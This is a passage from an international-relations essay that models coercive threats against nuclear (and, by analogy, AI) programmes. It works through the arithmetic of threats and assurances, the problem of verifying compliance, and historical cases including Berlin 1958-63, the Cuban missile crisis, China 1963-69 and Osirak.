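The best target for a threat may change as the programme advances. In a later paper, Bas and Coe conclude that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal, but a late deal requires the threat of immediate conflict and better terms for the owner. An owner that expects a generous late offer will turn down the early one and keep building, so economic threats may fail in the early stage,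 when they would otherwise be strong enough.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Let V be what the programme is worth to the owner, and A what the threatened asset is worth to it. Let p be the owner's estimate of the chance that the asset will come to harm if the programme continues, and q its estimate of the chance of harm if the programme stops. The owner stops when

(p − q) × A > V

The table is an illustration, with V = 40 and A = 100.

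| What the owner believes | p | q | (p − q) × A | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is fairly likely, even after it complies | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | No |
| Same threat, better assurance | 0.5 | 0.05 | 45 | Yes |
| Stronger threat, same assurance as in the top row | 0.65 | 0.2 | 45 | Yes |
| Much stronger threat, much worse assurance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | No |

Reducing q by fifteen points helps as much as raising p by fifteen, but governments tend to focus on raising p, by sending ships and making speeches. The bottom row shows how that effort can be wasted. If the owner concludes from the ships that the challenger intends to hurt it whatever it does, q rises along with p. And if V is greater than A, the threat fails even when the owner fully believes it.

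The two chances correspond to two questions that, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, any rational target asks: how likely is punishment if I resist, and how likely is restraint if I comply? Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power raises both p and q, because a strong challenger is better able both to carry out its threat and to come back with another demand. They cannot say in general which effect is larger. They propose that strong states build a reputation for restraint by leaving alone those who gave way to them before. Such a reputation lowers q and, they argue, need not lower p.

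Iraq is one of their examples of a target with no such faith. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained in the 1990s that the country had no guarantee against another attack, whether or not it cooperated with UN weapons inspectors. So p and q looked about the same to Aziz, and no threat can work on a government that believes they are. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not press for his removal, and got them before he dismantled his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, and other programme owners almost certainly noticed.

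The choice of asset may also affect q. Cebul and colleagues discuss Max Abrahms's argument, from his work on terrorism, that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods. If this is also true of states, a challenger that threatens a city over a laboratory will find it harder to convince the owner that the laboratory is all it wants than a challenger that threatens a tariff. However, *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* finds that threats are widely useful but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

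### Gaining delay and gaining consent

A strike on the programme buys time even if the owner never gives in, whereas harm to anything else helps the challenger only if the owner decides to stop. This difference affects whether the owner believes the threat. Suppose a delay is worth 30 to the challenger, which would lose 20 by launching an air strike on the programme and 10 in trade by closing the owner's main port. If the owner refuses to stop, the air strike still leaves the challenger 10 better off, while closing the port leaves it 10 worse off and the programme untouched. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that, in game theory, a commitment is credible when keeping it would be rational when the time comes. By that test only the air strike is credible, although closing the port would be a smaller loss for the challenger and kill nobody.

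The test is too strict for harm that continues over time. Once the port has closed, the owner loses money every week and may change its mind. If stopping the programme is worth 60 to the challenger, and the challenger loses 10 by closing the port, the closure makes sense whenever its chance of success is better than one in six. That chance depends on how stubborn the owner is, which the challenger has to guess.

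A challenger may also carry out its threat to build a reputation. If it worries about five possible programmes, it might close the first owner's port to show the other four that its threats are serious. Scholars disagree about how well this works. Some hold that states judge a threat by the power behind it and give little weight to past behaviour. Owners have reputations to consider too. Todd Sechser, whose work Cebul and colleagues build on, argues that weak states sometimes fight strong ones, even when they expect to lose, to discourage further demands. An owner has more to gain from resisting if it expects to face more challengers.

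A challenger can also commit itself in advance. Patell and Guest describe "tying hands", which means arranging to be worse off if one later breaks one's word, for example by giving it so publicly that voters and allies would notice. A legislature could go further and pass a law that closes the ports to the owner's ships on the day the owner tests a weapon. However, some researchers doubt that leaders suffer much for breaking promises. A punishment that a law imposes automatically may also be slow to lift, which raises q. Promises also depend on who is in office, and Patell and Guest point out that governments change and so do the aims of the people in them. The same problem affects any promise by the leader in an AI race not to misuse its lead.

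Assurance, however, is easier when the threat is against an unrelated asset. Once the owner has stopped its programme, closing its port would cost the challenger money for no purpose, so the owner has good reason to expect the challenger to leave the port alone. It has less reason to think its laboratory is safe, because the challenger might still bomb it to make sure the programme has ended. This advantage disappears if the challenger wants the threatened asset for its own sake. In the imagined dispute, the challenger had claimed the island for years, so the owner could more easily believe a threat to blockade it than a promise to lift the blockade and go home.

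Even a successful threat leaves the commitment problem unsolved, because the owner has promised to stop the programme but may want to restart it once the pressure eases. The challenger therefore has to maintain the threat, perhaps for decades, and bear the continuing burden that Powell weighed against that of an attack.

### Linking issues and mixing means

A threat against an unrelated asset is a hostile form of issue linkage. Much of the theory of linkage is about friendlier bargains. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linking two issues can produce a deal when each alone would leave one side worse off. Suppose that pausing a programme would cost the owner 40 and be worth 60 to the challenger, while a trade treaty would cost the challenger 30 and be worth 50 to the owner. Neither government would make its concession alone, but if they exchange the two, the challenger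 gains 30 overall and the owner gains 10. Linkage also matters to Fearon's argument, since states that can add a payment or a concession elsewhere seldom face a dispute they truly cannot divide.

James Sebenius's 1983 article on negotiation arithmetic showed that adding issues or parties can eliminate room for agreement as well as create it. When the challenger brings the island into the dispute over AI, the islanders and the ally that governs them gain a stake in the outcome, and they may reject a settlement that satisfies the two main rivals. Arthur Stein's 1980 article on the politics of linkage distinguished links that both sides want from links that one side imposes. An owner may accept the pause and the treaty as a fair trade, yet reject the same pause when the challenger demands it as a condition of keeping a treaty already in force. The material result could be the same, but the owner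 would have given in to a threat and might expect another.

Cross-domain deterrence is the use of threats in one domain, such as the sea or trade, to prevent unwelcome actions in another, such as cyberspace or orbit. A central idea in the work of Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, who edited a 2019 book on the subject, is that military means are not interchangeable. Troops on a border show commitment because they are hard to withdraw. Ships are easier to move, so they are more flexible but show less commitment. Cyberattacks often depend on secrecy, because a challenger that announces which computers it can disable gives their owner a chance to fix them.

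On this reasoning, hacking suits sabotage of the programme better than threats against other assets, because a threat needs a known sender and a stated condition, while sabotage can work even if the owner never learns who did it. Mueller similarly argues that threats of punishment are less effective at protecting AI projects when an attack may be deniable, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

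### Checking that the owner has stopped

An owner can also say that it has stopped and carry on in secret. Suppose the challenger catches such cheating with probability d, and treats an owner that it does not catch as though it had complied. For honesty to pay, the condition becomes

d × (p − q) × A > V

In the successful case in the second row of the table, (p − q) × A was 45 and V was 40, so the challenger would have to catch about 89 percent of secret programmes. If it also wrongly accused 5 percent of honest owners, it would have to catch about 94 percent, because an owner that may suffer anyway gains less from being honest.

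Detection on that scale is conceivable for a reactor, because outsiders can see whether it gives off heat, and inspectors can count the fuel rods and seal the equipment. An idle AI project is far harder to recognise. The computers may still be running at full power for banks or film studios, and a technician with the right files could resume the forbidden work without moving any machines. A challenger might notice a very large training run because it needs so many chips and so much electricity, but would still have to find out what the run was for. According to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the papers that Kreps and colleagues published, monitoring would mean intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. An owner that had stopped the work might still refuse such access.

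Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. These measures could help a challenger tell a weapons system from a shopping assistant, but they would not show whether an owner had stopped training a general-purpose model, which could serve as either.

### When the owner makes the threat

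The owner can use the same arithmetic to protect its programme. Suppose the challenger values a strike on the programme at 30, and the owner threatens a city that the challenger values at 200. If the challenger sees a 30 percent chance of losing the city after a strike and a 2 percent chance otherwise, striking adds an expected loss of 56. That exceeds the 30 it would gain, so it holds back. The threat does not have to be very believable, because the city is so valuable to the challenger and so unlikely to be lost if it does not strike.

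The owner's threat also has a weakness, because shelling a city would not restore a destroyed reactor. After an attack, the owner's leaders would have to decide whether revenge was worth the war that might follow. But they may still have something to protect, such as hidden sites or a programme they intend to rebuild, and retaliation could discourage a second strike. If the attack left the owner with nothing to lose, it would no longer have that motive for retaliating, but it would also lose most of its reasons for restraint.

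The owner can convincingly promise that the city will be safe this year if nobody attacks. The challenger may still decide to risk the city, because the owner's promises about how it will behave once the programme has succeeded are less convincing.

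## West Berlin in the nuclear disputes of 1958 to 1963

Within four years, West Berlin was exposed to threats from both a challenger and an owner in nuclear disputes to which it was unrelated. The Soviet Union put pressure on the city from 1958, and one explanation is that it was acting as a challenger, trying to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was the owner of missiles in Cuba that the United States wanted removed, and Washington feared that Moscow would respond to an attack on them by seizing West Berlin.

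### An exposed city

After the Second World War, American, British and French troops held the western half of Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside communist East Germany. Supplies came by three highways, three air corridors, railways and waterways (Harrison 1993, *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'*). The Soviets could therefore apply pressure in small amounts, for example by holding up a convoy for a day, and stop whenever they liked.

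The garrison could not have held out against the forces around it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told East Germany's leaders in June 1959 that he had invited the British prime minister to send 100,000 troops, because in a crisis they would be surrounded, "in a trap". Harrison translated the record of their talks, which appeared alongside Selvage's *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*.

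The Western powers could not abandon West Berlin either. According to the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis*, American credibility in NATO, and above all in West Germany, depended on it. The Western powers also did not recognise East Germany as a state, so even showing a pass to an East German guard might look like a concession. In a secret cable, the American mission in the city warned that handing the checkpoints to East Germany would be a trap to obtain recognition.

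### From the ultimatum to the tanks

On 10 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that he would turn over Soviet control functions in Berlin to East Germany. On 27 November he gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a German peace treaty and make West Berlin a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes. This was a compellent threat that East Germany would carry out.

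Khrushchev soon weakened his threat over Berlin. *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (Zubok, 1993) describes how, shortly after the ultimatum, a KGB officer passed Vice-President Richard Nixon a note saying "Don't worry about Berlin" and assuring him that there would be no war over it. The note may have helped to convince the Americans that they would be safe if they complied, but it also suggested that the same would be true if they refused.

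The deadline passed in May 1959 while the four powers' foreign ministers were meeting in Geneva, with both German states as observers. Khrushchev visited President Eisenhower that September and put off the Berlin question again. A summit in Paris collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane.

Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy proposed that each side accept the existing position. Khrushchev had hoped for an offer on Germany, and he repeatedly used the word "war" and renewed the ultimatum. "It's going to be a cold winter," Kennedy told him. Trauschweizer recounts that American security advisers thought Khrushchev would probably provoke a crisis that autumn or winter to expel the Western garrisons. On 25 July Kennedy declared that unilateral action against West Berlin would mean war, and announced military preparations.

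By then eight or nine thousand East Germans were leaving every week, according to E-International Relations' *A Bone in the Throat*. *When the Wall Went Up* (2021), which draws on British documents, describes how a patrol woke Brigadier L.F. Richards of the British military police early on Sunday 13 August. He drove to the Brandenburg Gate and found East Germany closing the border with concrete and barbed wire, and vehicles unloading police and soldiers "as far as the eye could see".

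The builders of the Berlin Wall stayed on East Berlin's territory. They began with wire and switched to concrete blocks only after it was clear that the West would not resist, according to the Wilson Center's *East Germans Pressured Soviets to Build the Berlin Wall*. Kennedy had promised to fight for West Berlin, but the Wall did not extend into it. The Western governments protested and did little else.

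American and Soviet forces came closest to fighting in late October, after East German guards demanded papers from American officials entering East Berlin. American and Soviet tanks ended up facing each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point. Soviet intelligence had wrongly told Khrushchev that Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, was ready to storm the Wall. Khrushchev doubted that Kennedy was behind any such plan. By Zubok's account, he contacted Kennedy, and they quickly ended the confrontation. Khrushchev abandoned his deadline the same month.

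### The case for a nuclear motive

In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that although both blocs could live with the division of Europe, the German question brought them close to nuclear war, especially the issue of whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. A West Germany with its own bomb would depend less on American protection and might take more risks to change its borders. On this view, the Soviet Union faced a commitment problem, since nothing Bonn promised in 1958 would bind it once it had the bomb.

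Trachtenberg works mainly from Western government records, which show how willing Eisenhower was to share nuclear weapons with allies and include Soviet complaints about it. In December 1957 NATO had adopted a plan to station intermediate-range missiles in Europe, with the warheads under American control. George and Smoke (1974) write in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959* that by the autumn of 1958 nuclear-armed missiles were soon to arrive on German soil for the first time. In February 1960 Eisenhower told reporters that the United States should not deny its allies "what our potential enemy already has". Khrushchev wrote to ask whether that meant arming West Germany, and threatened to give nuclear weapons to friendly countries in return. He was bluffing, because he had already decided not to give any to China.

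Soviet files opened after the Cold War support part of the argument. In the spring of 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and his foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Smirnov, that they were about to adopt a programme of nuclear armament. Khrushchev replied with a harsh note and cut off a confidential channel to Adenauer. On 5 October 1958, five weeks before the Berlin speech, Smirnov warned Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, that in West Germany "atomic armament is now legalized". He proposed joint pressure to slow the growth of West German forces, and thought a delay of two to three years would be a serious gain.

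Harrison agrees that the documents confirm that this fear was an important influence on Soviet policy. But she gives more weight than earlier scholars did to East Germany's failing economy and to Ulbricht's pressure on Moscow. Another explanation is that Khrushchev wanted recognition for East Germany and prestige for himself. The three motives could easily have coexisted, but each would probably have produced a different pattern of events.

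| Main Soviet aim | When pressure should rise | When it should ease |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear weapons from West Germany | Bonn moves towards getting them | Bonn or Washington rules them out |
| Keep East Germany from emptying | More people leave | The border closes |
| Win recognition and prestige | The West refuses to deal with East Germany | The West agrees to talks and summits |

### Testing the explanations

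The nuclear explanation fits the start of the crisis fairly well, though even there the timing is awkward. Soviet worry had eased somewhat in the summer of 1958, when Charles de Gaulle, France's new leader, cancelled a joint nuclear project with West Germany. Khrushchev also had a more direct way to pursue the issue, because Poland had just renewed its proposal for a nuclear-free zone covering both German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Selvage concludes that in choosing the Berlin ultimatum, Khrushchev put recognition of East Germany ahead of regional disarmament.

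On the day of the speech, Khrushchev explained his plan to the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka. In the published excerpt from the minutes, Khrushchev complains that West Germany has joined NATO and predicts that Western governments will have to turn to East Germany about transport, but he does not mention West German nuclear weapons. In the talks of June 1959, Ulbricht kept returning to the subject because he thought constant discussion of a ban was the only way to "isolate Adenauer". When Ulbricht brought up atomic disarmament again at the second meeting, Khrushchev agreed, then said the main thing was to raise East Germany's standard of living.

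The exodus of refugees from East Germany explains the building of the Wall in 1961 much better than it explains Khrushchev's ultimatum of 1958. By the end of 1958 more than nine in ten refugees were leaving through Berlin, and by 1961 the total had reached a fifth of East Germany's population, according to the Wilson Center's *From Plowshares to Swords*. Closing the border was the obvious remedy, but Harrison (2004) argues in *Moscow Stonewalled Until 1961* that the Soviet Union resisted it until that year. In March 1961 Ulbricht proposed it to the Soviet bloc's leaders, and Khrushchev sided with those who objected. He changed his mind only after Kennedy's speech in July.

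Historians disagree about whose project the Wall was. According to a CIA history that relies on Harrison's research, it was almost wholly East German. In Zubok's version, which draws on Khrushchev's memoirs, Khrushchev took up Ulbricht's idea, proposed concrete instead of wire, and had a Soviet marshal work out the plan. In both accounts, the crisis eased once the border closed, although nobody had promised anything about West German weapons. That is hard to explain if nuclear fear was the only motive. A defender of Trachtenberg could reply that the dispute was not yet over, since American and Soviet diplomats later discussed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Those talks produced no agreement on Germany.

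The wish for recognition best explains why Khrushchev relaxed and renewed his deadlines. He relaxed them when the West admitted East German observers to Geneva and Eisenhower invited him to America, and renewed them when he gained nothing at Vienna. In June 1959 he told Ulbricht that he did not know whether he would ever sign the separate treaty. It was useful as a "Damocles' sword" to hold over the West. Zubok adds that Khrushchev was influenced by the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, in which he thought he saw the Americans accept "two Chinas" under pressure, and hoped that they would accept two Germanys in the same way.

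Records of Khrushchev's conversations show which arguments he used, but they are weaker evidence of which ones motivated him, since he was usually trying to win somebody over. He told Gomułka, for instance, that his defeated rivals in the Kremlin had been ready to abandon Poland's western border, and presented himself as its defender, though he had made veiled threats against it himself a year earlier.

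Khrushchev may not have ranked his own aims. Zubok calls the ultimatum "ninety percent improvisation", and the Soviet foreign minister drafted the treaties only a month after the speeches. On 10 November Khrushchev told Gomułka that he did not intend to approach the Western powers, but seventeen days later he offered them negotiations. When Zubok and Harrison wrote in 1993, the minutes of the Soviet leadership's meetings and the KGB's archives were still closed. Notes of some leadership meetings have since been released, but they are terse. The evidence supports a modest version of Trachtenberg's claim, in which fear of a nuclear West Germany helped to start the pressure on Berlin but does not explain most of the shifts in that pressure.

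### Berlin and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Soviet Union already knew how to build such missiles, and the dispute that followed was about where it could deploy them. An air strike would therefore have succeeded if it destroyed the missiles on the island, even if it did not set back Soviet engineering.

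In early September 1962, before Kennedy knew about the missiles in Cuba, the most disturbing news to reach him was about Khrushchev and Berlin, according to *Monday, September 10, 1962*, a section of a volume of transcripts from his secret recordings. The recordings also cover the ExComm, the group of advisers who met throughout the missile crisis.

On 19 October 1962, the military chiefs agreed to recommend a massive air strike on Cuba without warning and then met President Kennedy, according to *Friday, October 19, 1962*. Kennedy told them that an attack would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", according to extracts published by History News Network. He said the European allies already thought he had a fixation about Cuba and would blame "the Americans who lost Berlin". He also feared that if the Soviets took the city by force, he could respond only with nuclear weapons. Seizing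 Berlin in response to an attack on Cuba would have been what Kahn called compound escalation.

Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, cited Berlin as a reason to attack the missiles in Cuba. He thought that if the United States left them alone, the Soviets would conclude that it was retreating and push harder in Berlin. Kennedy partly agreed, and said that doing nothing would leave him with a Berlin problem anyway. The threat to the city was therefore a reason to avoid both a surprise attack and accepting the missiles, and a naval blockade was an option between the two.

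Berlin was one of several reasons for choosing the blockade. An air strike might have missed some missiles, and several advisers disliked the idea of a surprise attack by a large country on a small one. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs complained that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the White House, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. The recordings show that Kennedy raised Berlin early and took it seriously, but they cannot establish whether he would have ordered the strike if the city had been safe.

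US officials were unsure whether to mention West Berlin publicly. The same notes record a decision to remove direct references to the city from Kennedy's draft speech. But in the speech he gave on 22 October, he warned the Soviet Union against any hostile move there, trying to deter a reprisal that Khrushchev had not threatened.

In Moscow, Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov suggested that the Soviets respond to American pressure over Cuba by acting against West Berlin. Khrushchev sharply rejected the idea, according to a memoir by his aide Oleg Troyanovsky that Zubok cites. West Berlin thus gave the Soviet missiles some protection even though Khrushchev apparently did not intend to act against the city. Its exposure and three years of earlier pressure were enough to make Kennedy's advisers expect a reprisal.

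### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had its own nuclear missiles near the Soviet Union, the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy. They were an unrelated asset, though similar to the weapons in Cuba, and they became a possible concession in the dispute. On 20 October, two days before Kennedy announced the blockade, a speaker at the National Security Council said the United States would have to be prepared to withdraw them, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). The speaker saw no way to negotiate the removal of the Soviet missiles without offering something in return.

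In his private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, according to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*. The next day he publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey as well. That evening Kennedy privately gave a hedged promise to withdraw them later, according to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was removing his own missiles from Cuba. Bernstein adds that the documents do not establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

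The deal depended on secrecy. The Jupiters had little military value by then, but trading them away in public would have shown all of Washington's allies that it might bargain with their defences. Kennedy misled Eisenhower about the trade and lied to Harry Truman, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. The National Security Archive reports that when the US Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963, in operations called Pot Pie I and Pot Pie II, Air Force leaders did not know why.

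Turkey and Italy, which hosted the Jupiter missiles, suspected a deal to remove them. Burr and Nuti report in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Turkey's defence minister warned that the removal would hurt "confidence" in the United States, and that Henry Kissinger found that almost everyone in Italy's leadership believed there had been a deal. The secret promise shows that Moscow succeeded in linking the two sets of missiles, though through an exchange rather than a threat against Turkey.

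### West Germany without the bomb

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but this did not rule out getting them from an ally or helping to make them elsewhere. In August 1963 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. It still had no nuclear weapons of its own, and the United States kept custody of the warheads stationed there for West German forces.

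Trachtenberg saw this as part of a wider settlement in which American troops stayed in Germany, Bonn did without an independent nuclear force, and the Soviets left West Berlin alone. No document sets out such a bargain. A review of the book in Kirkus Reviews notes that, on this account, relations within NATO mattered as much as those between Washington and Moscow. The threat to Berlin could have worked through the alliance, because Bonn needed American help to protect the city and so found it harder to defy Washington over nuclear weapons. Washington also had its own reasons for putting pressure on allied nuclear programmes.

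The pressure also risked bringing about what Moscow feared, a nuclear-armed West Germany. A week before the Wall went up, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed to his allies that they respond to Soviet action over Berlin by speeding up the nuclear arming of NATO countries. Soviet intelligence reported the proposal to Khrushchev, and Zubok reads it as a euphemism for arming West Germany. The project that de Gaulle cancelled in 1958 had ended before any ultimatum.

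West Germany's position in 1963 was not final, either. It signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. *Trading Power*, a history of West German foreign policy, finds that the country's renunciation of military power was neither inevitable nor steady. Smirnov had hoped in 1958 for a delay of two or three years, and five years later West Germany still had no bomb. Soviet pressure on Berlin probably made a West German bomb less attractive to Washington, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

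## Planned strikes on nuclear programmes and what could be hit in return

In October 1962 Kennedy had to weigh an air strike on the missiles in Cuba against the possible loss of West Berlin. Leaders faced similar choices over several nuclear programmes in the following decades. Five cases between 1963 and 1994 are worth comparing because the states running the programmes differed greatly in what they could hit in return.

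| Case | What the challenger planned | What the owner could hit | What the two sides said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | American air raids, sabotage or commando landings | Taiwan, US bases in East Asia | Kennedy hinted at "steps"; no known Chinese threat to Taiwan over the programme | No strike; China tested a bomb |
| China, 1969 | A Soviet strike on nuclear sites, perhaps only a bluff | The Soviet Far East, by land | Soviet hints; China promised a "people's war" | No strike; border talks began |
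| Iraq, 1981 | An Israeli air raid on a reactor | Very little | Israel complained publicly about the programme | Israel destroyed the reactor; Iraq built a larger, secret programme |
| India and Pakistan, 1983–88 | A reported Indian air raid on Kahuta | Indian nuclear sites | Pakistan gave a private warning | No strike; an agreement not to attack nuclear sites |
| North Korea, 1994 | An American strike on Yongbyon | Seoul | The "sea of fire" threat | No strike; North Korea froze the site |

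### China, 1963–64

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to trace what his administration considered doing about it. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways of making China sign a treaty against nuclear tests. Some, such as conventional bombing, were aimed at the nuclear sites. Others, including a naval blockade and even a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, would have left the sites alone.

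Curtis LeMay, who had argued for bombing Cuba six months earlier, signed the covering memo. It called using overt force against China "unrealistic", because China might sign the treaty under pressure and then break it. The memo also said that China would probably retaliate if the United States acted alone, but that an air strike with Soviet cooperation might bring "quick acquiescence".

The Kennedy administration considered offering Moscow a concession on another issue in return for help against China's nuclear programme. The United States was planning a NATO missile fleet, the multilateral force, that would give West Germany a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and Moscow strongly opposed it. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, later said that Kennedy would have given up the fleet in return for Soviet action against China, "if necessary physically". Secretary of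 State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the plan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) offers a little more evidence that he did. It describes a record in which Foster raised the idea of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites, presumably a bombing that Washington and Moscow would pass off as a mistake.

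In December 1963 the Pentagon finished a plan for conventional air raids on China's nuclear facilities, but it needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering nuclear weapons instead. Taiwan's government had earlier proposed a commando raid. President Kennedy had asked whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

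In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, completed the first detailed civilian study of a strike on China's nuclear sites. He thought that the United States might not have found all the sites, and that destroying the known ones would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. The United States would also lose support abroad if it attacked without provocation. Johnson had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia. If he was right, a strike offered little benefit to weigh against these risks.

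His doubts about the intelligence were justified. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that American analysts believed was behind schedule. They had assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test than to launch an "unprovoked" attack alone, and he agreed. The advisers kept open the option of bombing the nuclear sites if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. Taiwan's exposure was one of many considerations. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Ten days after the decision, the Soviet ambassador turned down another request for cooperation.

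China tested its bomb on 16 October. Taiwan was the place most exposed to retaliation, but its government then demanded an attack on the nuclear sites before China could put its bombs on missiles or aircraft. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, thought his regime was the main target. A third party that might suffer from a strike does not always oppose it, because it may fear the finished weapon more.

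### China, 1969: the programme as the outside asset

Five years later the Soviet Union itself hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. The two countries' main quarrel was over their border, and destroying the sites would not have settled who owned the disputed islands. The nuclear programme was therefore the unrelated asset in this case, and Moscow threatened it to make China negotiate.

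*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) reconstructs the crisis from Chinese, Russian and American sources. On 2 March, about 300 Chinese troops hidden on Zhenbao, a small river island, ambushed a group of Soviet border guards. Chinese leader Mao Zedong apparently meant to deter further Soviet pressure. Moscow instead saw China as an aggressive neighbour, and on 15 March the two armies fought a much larger battle there.

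The Soviets then offered talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons. Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio broadcast in Mandarin about the power of Soviet rockets. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, dismissed all this as "an empty show of strength", and his government put off answering two formal proposals for talks.

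By the end of August 1969, Chinese leaders had come to take the threat of a Soviet attack seriously. Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities in June, and on 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been sounding out other governments about such an attack. China began preparing to evacuate its cities the same day. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and the two governments agreed that formal talks would begin on 20 October.

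Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence and thinks Moscow's soundings of foreign governments made the difference. China had ignored public boasts, but it reasoned that Moscow would not consult other governments about an attack it did not intend to make. The Hoover Institution gives more weight to the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh in early September, which offered both sides a chance to start talking. The funeral helps to explain how they made contact, but not why China had begun preparing for war a week earlier.

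China's few missiles and bombers might not have survived a first strike, so its threat to retaliate relied on its enormous army and population. Zhou told Kosygin that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and would "fight to the bitter end". Chinese troops could have threatened Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the Trans-Siberian Railway. A senior Soviet defector later recalled that the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese.

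That fear can only have prevented a strike if Moscow was seriously considering one. Gerson finds no evidence that it seriously considered a nuclear attack. It may have given more thought to a conventional air raid. In 2010, a Chinese magazine claimed that Washington had held Moscow back by threatening nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet targets. American records do not support this claim and show that officials decided to stay neutral.

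The Chinese leaders felt no safer after agreeing to talk. They noticed from the minutes of the airport meeting that Kosygin had never expressly ruled out a nuclear strike. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, suspected that the negotiations were cover for a surprise attack. Lin proposed emptying a reservoir near Beijing so that the Soviets could not blow up the dam, until Zhou pointed out that this would flood dozens of communities. By mid-October the leaders had left the capital, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

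The Soviet hints had made harm seem likely whether or not China complied, which by the earlier calculation should have weakened the threat. China attended a meeting anyway, probably because doing so was such a small concession. Moscow gained nothing larger, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two sides did not reach a conclusive settlement for more than a decade.

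### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israel carried out the kind of strike that others had only planned. Eight of its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in under two minutes. Iraq could do little to retaliate because it was in the first year of a war with Iran, had no border with Israel, and did not yet have the longer-range missiles it fired at Israeli cities in 1991.

Israel had tried less visible methods first. Its agents blew up reactor parts at a French factory in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have caused a meltdown.

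Supporters of the raid say it caused a long delay, which Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put at up to 15 years. Reiter argues there was much less to delay. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel thought the reactor could make about 8 kilograms a year, France about 4 and the Iraqis themselves about 2. Making enough for one weapon would also have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times in front of French technicians. France could then have cut off the fuel.

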